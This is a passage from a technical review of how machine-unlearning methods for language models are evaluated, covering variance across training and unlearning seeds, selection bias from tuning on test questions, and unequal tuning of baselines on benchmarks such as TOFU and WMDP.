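$$J = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}} \cdot \frac{c_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{unlearn}}}}$$

rounded up, where $c_{\text{train}}$ is the cost of one training run and $c_{\text{unlearn}}$ that of one unlearning run with its evaluation. In their experiments this mostly came to between one and five. The rest of the budget should go to training more models.

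An average over seeds can also hide outright failures. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 methods on image classifiers, each from ten original models with different initial weights. It put a method in a separate "failed" group unless the method produced a usable model from all ten. A method's failure rate may matter more than its average performance to someone who has to run unlearning only once, on one model.

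### Language models fine-tuned on TOFU

Lanyon and colleagues also ran a small test on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with five training seeds, then ran several unlearning methods once on each resulting model. They used the smallest task, which covers two authors and 40 questions. They report that for some methods, results from individual seeds spanned nearly the full range of possible outcomes in both forget quality and general ability. One of these methods was gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the forget answers less likely.

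Forget quality is a p-value, and with 40 questions it exaggerates modest differences between models. If the largest gap from the retain model is 6 questions out of 40 with one seed and 12 with another, forget quality drops from about 0.81 to about 0.05, which is most of its range. Reporting the gap itself for every seed would show how far apart the models were.

Gradient ascent's scores for general ability, which are not p-values, also varied widely, so the p-value cannot account for all the variation, and the unlearned models evidently did differ. But Lanyon and colleagues ran each method only once per trained model, so their test measures the total variance and cannot separate the variance due to training from that due to unlearning. The test supports the claim that one run is too few for these methods, but it is weak evidence that the training seed is the main cause of the variance.

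Several recent papers report much smaller spreads on language models. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) compares three methods over three seeds on TOFU, and the standard deviation of its own method's aggregate score is at most 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports an overlap with the forgotten answers of 0.027 ± 0.005 over three unlearning seeds on one of its two models. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) adds a new loss to the SimNPO method and reports a gain of 0.100 ± 0.003 in its overall score across three seeds.

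The spread in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* comes only from unlearning seeds, so it cannot support that paper's conclusion that the behaviour does not depend on "any single training draw" if that phrase includes the original training. The term "training seeds" in the other two papers may also refer only to the unlearning run, since unlearning is itself a form of training. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) states explicitly that its four runs of the unlearning method NPO, which used identical settings, all started from the same model.

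The other reason is that three runs give a very poor estimate of a standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the observed value to more than six times it. An observed standard deviation of 0.005 is therefore compatible with a true value of 0.03. With ten runs, the upper limit falls to 1.8 times the observed value.

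Large effects can still be detected with three seeds. The gain of 0.100 in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.11, after allowing for the small number of runs. The interval is narrow partly because the comparison is paired, with the old and new versions run on the same three seeds. The paper also reports a reduction of 0.101 ± 0.032 in how readily the model relearned the forgotten answers, with a much wider interval of about 0.02 to 0.18.

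### Why small differences can grow during unlearning

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He et al., 2025) repeated its unlearning experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with four random seeds and tracked the probability that the model gave to the answers it was supposed to forget. The confidence intervals were narrow for the first few steps and then steadily widened, so a researcher who checks repeatability early in a run could badly underestimate the spread across seeds at the end.

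Their theory offers an explanation for gradient ascent. Take a linear model with parameters $\theta$, and let $X$ hold the inputs of $k$ forget examples and $y$ their answers. One step of gradient ascent on the squared error, with step size $\eta$, is

$$\theta_{t} = \theta_{t-1} + \frac{2\eta}{k} X^\top (X\theta_{t-1} - y)$$

Now apply the same step to two models that start from slightly different parameters, and subtract. The answers $y$ cancel, and the difference $\Delta$ between the models follows

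$$\Delta_t = \left(I + \frac{2\eta}{k}X^\top X\right)^{t} \Delta_0$$

where $I$ is here the identity matrix. Along any direction that the forget examples cover, each step multiplies the difference by a number greater than one. A difference that grows by 5 percent per step is about 19 times as large after 60 steps.

Yu and colleagues use this result for models trained on the same datasets in a different order, but it applies equally to models trained with different seeds, because the algebra does not depend on why the models differ. Language models are not linear, so this is only a plausible account of the widening intervals. By the same algebra, a method that moves a linear model toward a fixed target shrinks the differences. RMU's forget loss has a fixed target within each run, so RMU may be more repeatable than gradient ascent, although the target changes with the unlearning seed.

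In their main experiments, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on four datasets in turn, placing the data to be forgotten first, second, third or last. The order had a large effect. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, the average log-probability of the forgotten responses fell by 14.9 when those data came first and by 2.9 when they came last. In nearly all their tests, unlearning was slowest when it came directly after the model learned the forget data.

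This effect is systematic, so averaging over training seeds does not remove it. On TOFU, researchers normally start unlearning right after the model has learned about the fictional authors, whereas a model usually learns hazardous biology in pretraining and then goes through further training. Conclusions about how quickly a method works on TOFU may therefore not apply to knowledge the model learned long before unlearning began.

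### The first NeurIPS unlearning competition

In a 2023 unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, nearly 1,200 teams tried to make an age-guessing model forget the faces of certain people. The organisers' definition of success took random seeds into account. As Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, training and unlearning with different seeds produces a distribution of models, and so does retraining without the forget data. Unlearning succeeds to the extent that an observer cannot tell the two distributions apart, which cannot be tested with only one model from each.

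During the competition, the organisers ran each team's algorithm 512 times, all from the same original model, and compared the results with 512 retrained models. They later rescored the top entries using 20 estimates, each based on 1,024 new original models and 1,024 new retrained ones, or 20,480 of each in total.

The low-compute scoring clearly underestimated the score of one algorithm, by a team called Fanchuan. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that this algorithm added no explicit noise, so runs from a single starting model probably could not cover the range of retrained models. An intermediate design, which reused one set of 1,024 original models for every estimate, gave similar scores to the full design and the same ranking.

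Lanyon and colleagues describe these experiments as using single training seeds, which is true of the scoring during the competition but not of the later analysis. The later analysis supports their argument in one respect, because results from a single original model were misleading for the most deterministic method. But it also shows that the ranking of methods can remain stable when the evaluation reuses many trained models, which is encouraging for researchers who cannot train new ones for every estimate.

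### Hazardous knowledge from pretraining

Training with more seeds is practical on TOFU. Lanyon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in about ten minutes, so twenty models would take under four hours. Training time rises quickly with model size. Yu and colleagues needed two hours on four H100 GPUs to take a 1B model through their four stages, and a full day for a 14B model. Ten seeds for each of their four training orders on the 14B model would have taken 160 GPU-days before any unlearning. Because of the compute required, they reported confidence intervals only for small models.

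For WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, the relevant training run is pretraining. Sellam and colleagues repeated pretraining 25 times for BERT, a small model by current standards, and each run took four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. One test measured how strongly the model's guesses about who a pronoun refers to followed gender stereotypes about jobs. Accuracy hardly changed with the pretraining seed, but the correlation with the stereotypes ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Pretraining seeds can therefore affect a narrow behaviour a lot even when general scores are similar. Outside researchers who use Zephyr-7B for WMDP have no comparable set of repeated pretraining runs.

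Whether this gap matters depends on the claim. A developer releasing one model needs to know what that model can still do, and the results of other pretraining runs are irrelevant. The developer can run the unlearning method many times and test the exact weights it plans to release. A paper that recommends a method for other people's models makes a broader claim, for which testing on one base model gives a sample size of one.

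Researchers can still vary the unlearning seed, which also changes RMU's random direction. They can vary the order of the forget and retain texts separately from that direction to find out which matters more. They can also repeat the experiment on several base models. Base models differ in architecture and training data as well as in their seeds, and usually need different settings, so the spread between them does not estimate $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$, but it is closer to what a reader with another model wants to know.

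Each run uses just one random direction. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested a related method on Zephyr-7B. With one random vector for the whole run, WMDP accuracy fell from 54.4 to 26.5 percent, but with a new vector at every step the method failed to unlearn. The paper attributes the failure to changing targets, which pull the activations in conflicting directions so that the updates cancel out. Since a single run cannot average over many directions, researchers need several runs to learn how much the choice of direction matters.

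Published comparisons suggest that run-to-run differences on WMDP are not negligible. Dang and colleagues' Adaptive RMU had a 5.1-point advantage over plain RMU in biology, with an interval that excluded zero. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) also compares the two methods, on a model whose starting scores of 64.5 percent in biology and 44.3 in cybersecurity closely match Zephyr-7B's. In that comparison, plain RMU scored 28.0 percent in biology and Adaptive RMU 29.4, a 1.4-point disadvantage for Adaptive RMU. The two comparisons may have used different settings, so the change is not necessarily due to seeds. But the interval in the first comparison was based only on questions, so it did not show that a second experiment could reverse the result.

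### Combining seed error and question error

*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) reports results from only one seed but handles this limitation well. It gives confidence intervals for the test questions, states plainly that they do not measure variation between seeds, and does not try to reconstruct that variation from the available scores.

The two kinds of error add as variances. If a researcher tests every model on the same $n$ questions, the variance of the average score is approximately

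$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}{I} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{IJ} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{n}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{question}}$ measures how much the average model's success differs from question to question. The seed variances here refer to accuracy over all possible questions. A smaller remaining term, for luck on particular questions in particular runs, shrinks as either number grows. More seeds do nothing for the question term, and more questions do nothing for the seed terms.

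Researchers can estimate the total without working out each part by using a two-level bootstrap, which Sellam and colleagues call the Multi-Bootstrap. They start with a table that has one row for each question and one column for each trained model. If there are several unlearning runs per model, they average those first. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Draw as many columns as the table has, at random and with replacement, so that some models appear twice and others not at all.
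2. Draw the rows in the same way.
3. Compute the average score in the resulting table.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more and take the middle 95 percent of the averages as the confidence interval.

To compare two methods, a researcher should run both from the same trained models and use the same draws of models and questions, so that random variation common to both cancels out. When questions come in groups, the researcher should draw whole groups. For TOFU, this means drawing authors rather than single questions. Sellam and colleagues likewise drew 60 occupations rather than the 720 sentences about them.

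Sellam and colleagues compared two ways to reduce gender stereotypes, which gave average correlations of 0.256 and 0.192. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, resampling only the occupations gave 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.132. Accounting only for seeds would therefore have suggested a clear improvement that the full analysis does not support.

Bootstrapping over both seeds and questions requires a reasonable number of seeds. With a single seed, every draw selects that same seed, so the interval reflects only variation across questions. With three seeds, the bootstrap underestimates the seed variance by a third on average. When there are very few seeds, researchers should report every individual score and use a method that accounts for the small sample, such as one based on the t-distribution.

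A rough calculation for RMU shows how much variation between runs could matter on WMDP. RMU's biology score is 31.2 percent in the original result, 28.8 percent in the rerun by Dang and colleagues, and 28.0 percent in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, a standard deviation of 1.7 points. This spread includes any differences in settings and testing, and an estimate from three values is very uncertain. If it were the true spread between runs, the standard error of a single RMU score would rise from 1.3 points, which reflects only the sampling of questions, to 2.1. The interval around Adaptive RMU's 5.1-point advantage would widen from 1.7–8.5 to about −0.7 to 10.9, which includes zero.

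Ten runs would reduce the standard error of the RMU score to 1.4 points. With 1,273 questions, further runs could not reduce it below 1.3, so about ten unlearning seeds would be enough to make seed error a minor part of the total for this score. Running more seeds would not measure how much the score depends on the choice of Zephyr-7B.

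## Choosing settings and checkpoints by their test score

The questions and the random seed both add noise to a forget score, so a researcher who tries many configurations and publishes the lowest score tends to pick a model that scored well partly by chance. The size of this selection bias depends mainly on how many configurations the researcher compared and how noisy each score was.

### The best of several noisy scores

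Suppose a researcher tries $K$ configurations that all have the same true accuracy $p$ on the forget questions. Configuration $i$ gets the score

$$X_i = p + s\,Z_i$$

where $s$ is the standard error and the $Z_i$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. If the researcher reports the lowest score, its average value is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i X_i\big] = p - s\,m_K$$

where $m_K$ is the average of the largest of $K$ standard normal draws. The configurations are equally good, so the whole gap $s\,m_K$ is bias.

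At a true accuracy of 30 percent, $s$ is 1.3 points on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions and 4.6 points on a set of 100. The table includes 27 and 243 configurations because those are the sizes of the full grids for three and five settings with three candidate values each.

| Configurations compared | $m_K$ | Bias with 1,273 questions | Bias with 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.0 points | 7.1 points |
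| 27 | 2.00 | 2.6 points | 9.2 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.9 points | 10.3 points |
| 243 | 2.81 | 3.6 points | 12.9 points |

The bias grows slowly with the number of configurations tried. Trying 243 configurations instead of 50 adds only 0.7 points on the biology set, whereas cutting the number of questions from 1,273 to 100 more than triples the bias.

These figures are upper limits for searches of this kind, partly because real configurations differ in quality, which leaves less of the outcome to luck. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) tried five retain weights, two layers and five training lengths for RMU on Llama-3 8B, which makes 50 configurations. Most of them either left the model unaffected or badly damaged its general ability. Far fewer than 50 therefore had a realistic chance of being selected, so the effective $K$ was also far below 50.

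The other reason is that all the configurations answer the same questions. If the set happens to be hard, every score drops together, which does not affect which configuration wins. Let the errors of any two configurations have correlation $r$, and split each error into a shared part $Z_0$ and a separate part:

$$X_i = p + s\left(\sqrt{r}\,Z_0 + \sqrt{1-r}\,Z_i\right)$$

The shared part averages to zero over possible question sets, so only the separate part contributes to the bias:

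$$\text{bias} = s\,m_K\sqrt{1-r}$$

A correlation of 0.75 halves the bias, and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it to about a third. For the best of 50 configurations on the biology set, the remaining bias is 1.4 and 0.9 points, respectively.

A researcher can estimate $r$ from the answers to individual questions. If two configurations both have accuracy $p$, and exactly one of them is right on a share $d$ of the questions, then

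$$1 - r = \frac{d}{2p(1-p)}$$

At 30 percent accuracy, the correlation $r$ is 0.76 if two configurations disagree on 10 percent of the questions, and 0.52 if they disagree on 20 percent. Configurations with similar settings probably agree on most questions. But two models that have lost the relevant knowledge may pick letters for unrelated reasons, and then $r$ could be close to zero. This effect may therefore protect forget scores near the guessing level less than it protects retain scores.

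Differences between runs add to the bias. The three published RMU runs on Zephyr-7B averaged 29.3 percent in biology, and publishing only the lowest would have given a score 1.3 points below that average. If a seed really did produce weights with less biological knowledge, those weights will keep scoring lower, but anyone who runs the method again should expect the average.

Researchers usually also limit how much general ability the model may lose, for instance by discarding configurations that lose more than two points on MMLU. This filter biases the retain score upward. A configuration whose true accuracy is exactly at the limit passes half the time, and when it passes, its measured accuracy is on average 0.8 standard errors too high. That is about 0.3 points on the whole of MMLU, but about 4 points on a single subject with 100 questions. A published row of results can therefore overstate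 both how much the model forgot and how much it kept.

### Why training loss is a poor guide

In ordinary training, a falling loss usually means a better model, so researchers can judge progress without looking at test scores. Unlearning has two conflicting aims, and its loss can keep improving while the model gets worse.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, examined this on the TOFU task with 20 authors to forget. They ran unlearning on a Llama model with one billion parameters, using different seeds and learning rates, and mapped both the training loss and the test results across the space of possible weights. Their test measure was a deviation score,

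$$\mathrm{DS} = 100\sqrt{F^2 + (1-R)^2}$$

where $F$ and $R$ are the same metric on the forget and retain questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and lower scores are better. The training loss moved steadily in one direction, while the deviation score first improved and then worsened.

For example, suppose training lowers $F$ from 0.9 to 0.1 while $R$ falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The deviation score improves from 91 to 22. If more training takes $F$ to 0 and $R$ to 0.4, the score worsens to 60, even though the model reproduces less of the forgotten material.

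The maps cover small models and one benchmark, but a search in *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) shows a similar pattern on a larger model. Maharjan and Liu used gradient ascent to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget facts about Elon Musk, and measured perplexity, which rises as the model gives a text lower probability. The table shows the run at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶.

| Checkpoint | Perplexity on forget questions | Perplexity on the utility set |
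|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| Epoch 1 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| Epoch 2 | 4.8 × 10¹⁰ | 58 |
| Epoch 3 | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | 187 |

Gradient ascent is meant to raise perplexity on the forget set, so the last checkpoint is the best by that objective. By then the model had passed the limit of 100 that Maharjan and Liu set for damage to general ability, but the forget loss does not show where to stop.

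Researchers therefore have good reason to choose checkpoints by evaluation. Evaluation is also fast, which encourages large searches. Yang and colleagues needed 10.45 minutes for one unlearning run with a common baseline method on the one-billion-parameter Llama model, 2.67 minutes to compute all the metrics and 0.05 minutes to compute one. The $K$ in the formula counts every model a researcher scores, including saved checkpoints and mixtures of models, so it can be much larger than the number of training runs.

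### How published papers choose

For the first release of WMDP, Li and colleagues tuned CUT, the forerunner of RMU. They tried every layer from the third to the last, five training lengths from 10 to 1,000 steps, and five retain weights from 1 to 10,000. The retain weights they chose, 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and 7 for Yi-34B, are not among those five, so they evidently adjusted the values further. They describe no validation questions for this search, although they did split WMDP for another experiment. There, they trained simple classifiers on the model's activations using half of the questions and tested them on the other half.

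Zephyr-7B has 32 layers, so the full grid would contain 750 configurations. Even if all 750 were equally good and had independent errors, choosing among them by their score on that release's 1,520 biology questions would bias the result by less than four points on average, compared with the 36-point drop in biology accuracy.

Several later papers choose settings or models using the same benchmarks they report. *Beyond Forgetting* ran a grid search over retain weights and kept the combinations that did best on MMLU and WMDP. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) describes searching for the lowest WMDP accuracy and rejecting any trial whose retain loss rose by more than 0.1. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) chose models by the harmonic mean of a memorisation score and a utility score, following guidance from the OpenUnlearning library. Its grid for RMU had seven steering coefficients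 and three layers, or 21 configurations.

One exception is *GRU* (2025), which reports a grid search "on validation data" for its two settings, with 12 and 7 candidate values. Its description of the search omits the source of those data, which matters because neither WMDP nor TOFU has an official validation set.

No published audit appears to have counted how many unlearning papers choose their settings by test score. Thaker and colleagues' survey of 72 papers recorded the form of the evaluation, but not how researchers picked the model they evaluated. In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) write that comparisons typically rest on one checkpoint per method and, citing Dorna and colleagues, that the selection criterion changes which method appears best. Their description of typical practice is a specialist judgement rather than a count, and a handful of examples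 cannot show how common it is to choose by test score.

### Searches that use the benchmark as their guide

Some recent methods build the benchmark into an automated search. *EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) used a small language model to write unlearning loss functions as code. The search began with ten losses. For each loss, the program trained a model, evaluated it on the benchmark, and averaged its forget and utility scores. The language model then received the code and full results of the best five losses and wrote five variants of each. Finally, it wrote ten variants of each of the best three of those 25, for a total of 65 losses.

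On WMDP, the winning loss lowered the biology accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 73 to 25 percent, the level of guessing, with MMLU at 53 percent. Batorski and Swoboda describe the WMDP biology questions as the forget set and mention no held-out WMDP questions. They therefore used the same questions to train each candidate, choose among the 65 losses and produce the published score. Li and colleagues instead kept the questions out of training and used separate text.

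Picking the best of 65 candidates could make the biology score up to about 2.9 points too low if the errors were independent. The formula may understate the risk because it assumes all the candidates were fixed in advance. In this search, later loss functions built on features that had scored well earlier, some possibly by luck.

EvoMU's biology accuracy was two points lower than that of NPO, an established method, and selection noise could produce an advantage of that size. It could not explain EvoMU's nine-point lead on MMLU over SimNPO, which had the same biology score. Training on the test questions is a separate and more serious problem, because a model can learn to avoid the right answers to those 1,273 questions without losing the underlying knowledge of biology.

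Batorski and Swoboda checked for overfitting by applying the loss that won on TOFU, unchanged, to other benchmarks. In the WMDP test, the model scored 33 percent on biology and 62 percent on MMLU, which they take as evidence against simple overfitting. The search didn't use WMDP scores to choose this loss, so the WMDP result is free of that selection bias. But the check shows only that the formula transfers, because the model was still trained on the questions used to test it.

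EvoMU also repeated the whole search on TOFU with five seeds. General ability averaged 0.63 and ranged from 0.61 to 0.65, compared with the headline result of 0.65. The average is still well above SimNPO's 0.58, which supports the conclusion that EvoMU beats earlier methods on this measure. But the apparent improvement over the model before unlearning, which scored 0.62, shrinks from 0.03 to 0.01.

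Yang and colleagues average the weights of several unlearned models, a technique known as souping, instead of searching for a new loss. They keep the mixture that evaluates best. On TOFU, they compare mixtures by the deviation score, computed with extraction strength, a metric that is also part of the overall score they report. On WMDP and MUSE, they use all the reported metrics.

One of their two procedures, PerformanceSoup, starts with the best candidate and adds others one at a time, rejecting any that make the measured score worse. The final score on the selection metric therefore can't be worse than the best single candidate's, even if mixing has no real benefit. On WMDP, PerformanceSoup lowered the combined biology and cybersecurity accuracy by 0 to 0.6 points across seven unlearning methods. The standard error of that accuracy is about 0.8 points, so luck in the selection could account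 for all of these gains.

The evidence for the other procedure, EfficientSoup, is stronger. It blends the original model with two unlearned ones and evaluates about six blends. Forget accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.4 points, and MMLU rose for all seven methods, by as much as 4.9 points. The models it was compared with were also the best of several tuning runs, so much of the selection bias cancels. The larger MMLU gains are well beyond what noise would produce.

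### A real fit to a narrow kind of question

Even without luck, a configuration can be selected because it lowers accuracy on questions like those in the benchmark while leaving the same knowledge available in another form. New questions of the same kind would also give a low score, so researchers need questions that test the knowledge in a different way to detect the problem.

Li and colleagues withheld 122 sensitive biology questions from WMDP. Similar accuracy on the public and private questions is some evidence against a large selection bias, but not against a narrow fit, because the private questions have the same format and came from the same writing process.

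*ShadowBench* gives an example of a narrow fit. Maharjan and Liu trained models to forget 300 questions and answers that named Elon Musk, then asked multiple-choice questions that described him without naming him. One, for example, gave a fact about one of his companies and asked which other fact applied to the same person. They used only questions that the original model had answered correctly by identifying Musk, so its accuracy on them was 100 percent. After unlearning with three different methods, Qwen3-8B still answered 58 to 69 percent of them correctly. In about nine cases out of ten, its written reasoning included his name.

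Their rules for choosing a checkpoint kept the two kinds of question apart. They saved a checkpoint after each of three epochs at several learning rates, and applied three criteria in order:

1. The model must no longer produce Musk's name when asked about him directly.
2. Its output must not have degenerated into repeated symbols, and its perplexity on the utility set must stay below a soft limit of 100.
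3. Among the remaining checkpoints, the one with the highest perplexity on the forget questions wins.

The indirect questions were not used in this choice, so selecting the luckiest score cannot have biased the accuracy on them. The direct forget scores do have selection bias, because the third criterion selects the most extreme one.

The published grid does not quite match the rules. For four of the six combinations of model and method, another checkpoint under the utility perplexity limit of 100 had a higher forget perplexity than the chosen one. The check for degenerate output may explain the difference, but it relies on human judgement, and in one case the choice affects the main finding. For Qwen3-8B and a version of gradient ascent with a penalty for changes on retain data, Maharjan and Liu chose epoch 2, which had a forget perplexity of 70. Epoch 3 had a forget perplexity of 4,472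 and a utility perplexity of only 13.7. They describe epoch 3 as a catastrophic collapse and the point at which the indirect knowledge disappeared. For this method, the claim that knowledge survives unlearning therefore depends on agreeing that the model had collapsed by epoch 3. Perplexity on the retain questions supports their view, since it rose from 19 at epoch 2 to 121 at epoch 3.

### Lessons from image classification

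Machine-learning researchers have reused public test sets for decades, with less damage than many feared. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. But improvements on the old images went with even larger improvements on the new ones, whereas overfitting to the old test set would have made the new improvements smaller. They concluded that accuracy dropped because the new images were slightly harder.

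*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) reached a similar conclusion. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants can check their scores repeatedly on one part of the test data and the organisers decide the final ranking on another.

These results are a good reason not to dismiss every unlearning score from a tuned model. They are also consistent with the expected sampling error. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so a classifier with 75 percent accuracy has a standard error of 0.2 points. If we picked the best-scoring of 50 equally good classifiers, its score would overstate its accuracy by at most 0.4 points on average. The corresponding figure is 2.9 points for WMDP biology and 10.3 points for a 100-question subset.

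Unlearning also differs from image classification in that damaging the model can easily improve its score, since a lower forget score counts as better. A search for the lowest WMDP accuracy may therefore favour configurations that interfere with answering multiple-choice questions about biology, whether or not they remove the underlying knowledge. MMLU provides a partial check because it has the same four-choice format. It would reveal a general failure to handle that format, but not a failure limited to hazardous topics.

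### Which claims selection bias could overturn

Selection noise is too small to explain the large drops. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy by 32.5 points, about ten times the bias from choosing the best of 50 configurations. Estimates of how much knowledge remains are less reliable. If selection made RMU's score of 31.2 percent three points too low, the true accuracy would be 34.2 percent, and RMU would have removed 76 percent of the model's advantage over guessing instead of 84 percent.

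Selection bias matters more for claims that a model has reached the guessing level, since a model with a score of 25 percent chosen from many candidates could have a true accuracy of 27 or 28 percent. It also matters more for rankings of methods that differ by two or three points, particularly if researchers searched more configurations for one method than for another. It matters most for results on subsets of about 100 questions, where the bias alone can reach ten points.

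## Unequal tuning of new methods and baselines

Tuning one method more than another can distort a ranking even when no score is due to luck. Researchers who propose a new method usually try many settings for it, but they may run the baselines, the older methods they compare it with, at default settings or after a short search. A baseline's score can then be accurate for the settings used but worse than the method could achieve with better ones.

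Suppose two methods are equally good, and each works with a share $q$ of the configurations in its search range. The chance that at least one of $k$ random trials works is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If $q$ is 10 percent, this chance is 94 percent with 27 trials and 41 percent with 5. A researcher who gives the new method 27 trials and the baseline 5 has a 56 percent chance of finding that only the new method works. The researcher would report a large advantage that came entirely from the extra trials.

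Testing on fresh questions would expose selection bias but not unequal tuning, because an under-tuned baseline would do just as badly on them. Larger test sets and more seeds therefore only make a misleading gap look more certain. Unequal tuning can also distort results by much more than the few points that selection bias adds on WMDP biology, because poorly chosen settings can leave nearly all of the model's hazardous knowledge in place.

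### How much the settings matter

*Composable Interventions for Language Models* tried 50 configurations of RMU on Llama-3 8B, and most failed. The study kept one with a retain weight of 1,000 that acted on layer 3 and trained for 250 batches. Accuracy in repeated unlearning runs had a standard deviation of only about half a point, so seed variation is unlikely to explain the failures.

The same study found no effective RMU settings for Yi 1.5 9B Chat, although Li and colleagues had found some for the larger Yi-34B. The search may have missed effective settings, because the grid listed for Llama-3 8B kept the steering coefficient at its default, and Li and colleagues had needed very different values for different models. The study sensibly left the Yi results blank instead of presenting a failed configuration as RMU's performance.

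Yang and colleagues report that settings tuned on one model or dataset often fail on another. In their example, finding good settings took up to seven tuning runs, and changing the model or dataset required another six. Searching from the old settings was generally faster than starting from scratch, but a baseline that simply reuses its original paper's settings on a new model is probably under-tuned.

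### What tuning did for simple baselines

GradDiff (gradient difference), one of the simplest baselines, applies gradient ascent to the forget data and ordinary training to the retain data. Maini and colleagues had found it only slightly better than gradient ascent alone, but *Composable Interventions for Language Models* made it competitive with RMU on WMDP by giving the retain loss much more weight. The paper lists a grid of 308 hyperparameter combinations for GradDiff, about six times as many as for RMU.

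One of the study's tests combined unlearning with fine-tuning that edited some of the model's facts. With the better order of the two steps, GradDiff scored 29 percent on WMDP and 59 on MMLU, while RMU scored 28 and about 57. Reversing the order lowered GradDiff's MMLU score by 18 points and RMU's by only one, so GradDiff was less reliable. The search would also be hard to repeat exactly, because GradDiff's retain weight is 400 in the text but 40 in the table, and the chosen learning rate is not among the listed candidates.

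GradDiff looked much worse after a smaller search by Yang and colleagues, who tried six configurations on Zephyr-7B. The one they kept reduced combined biology and cybersecurity accuracy to 27.0 percent, but it also lowered MMLU from 58.5 to 44.4. The two studies used different models, so the number of trials may not explain the whole difference. Still, a reader who saw only the second result could easily conclude that GradDiff cannot preserve general ability.

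Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, tuned six methods on TOFU. They measured extraction strength, which is high when a model can complete an answer word for word from a small part of it. They first blended each unlearned model with the original to bring the retain scores close together. The table shows forget scores (lower is better) for five of the methods on Llama-2-7B.

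| Method | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| GradDiff | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| KL | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| NPO | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| RMU | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

KL, another simple variant of gradient ascent, penalizes changes to the model's predictions on retain data. On Llama-2-7B, either GradDiff or KL had the lowest score on every task. Results were more mixed on Phi-1.5, a smaller model, and on paraphrased answers. Across both models and both kinds of answer, one of these two baselines came first in 7 of 12 comparisons.

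These results support the claim that well-tuned simple methods can compete with newer ones, but they don't support a precise ranking, because the smallest task has only 40 questions and the blending matched the retain scores roughly. RMU may have done poorly because the method is weak or because the search missed its good settings.

Wang and colleagues also tested small changes to how KL trains. With 10 authors to forget on Llama-2-7B, stopping earlier reduced the forget score from 0.095 to 0.023 and raised the retain score from 0.72 to 0.79. The original gap between KL and NPO on this task was 0.015, so stopping earlier made nearly five times as much difference as the choice between the two methods.

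Temperature scaling, which rescales the model's raw outputs before they become probabilities, reduced KL's forget score from 0.28 to 0.07 with 20 authors. But the retain score was 0.09 lower, so heavier unlearning may account for part of that gain. If researchers use a trick like this only for their own method, readers may credit the improvement to the new loss. Wang and colleagues tested the tricks only on KL, so NPO might have improved as much with them.

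### Equal trial counts and unequal searches

Dorna and colleagues allocated 27 tuning trials to each of eight methods to make their comparison on TOFU fair, but the grids they list do not all have 27 combinations.

| Methods | Learning rates | Other settings | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, IdkNLL | 5, from 1 to 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 retain weights, from 1 to 10 | 20 |
| SimNPO | 3, from 1 to 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 settings with 2 values each | 24 |
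| IdkDPO, NPO, AltPO | 3, from 1 to 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 retain weights, from 1 to 5; 3 values of β, from 0.05 to 0.5 | 27 |
| RMU | 3, from 1 to 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 steering coefficients, from 1 to 100; 3 layers | 27 |
| UNDIAL | 3, from 1 to 30 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 retain weights, from 1 to 5; 3 values of β, from 3 to 30 | 27 |

The count for SimNPO is correct only if the two δs in its list refer to different settings. Running 20 trials instead of 27 matters little, because if 10 percent of configurations work, 20 random trials find at least one of them 88 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for 27.

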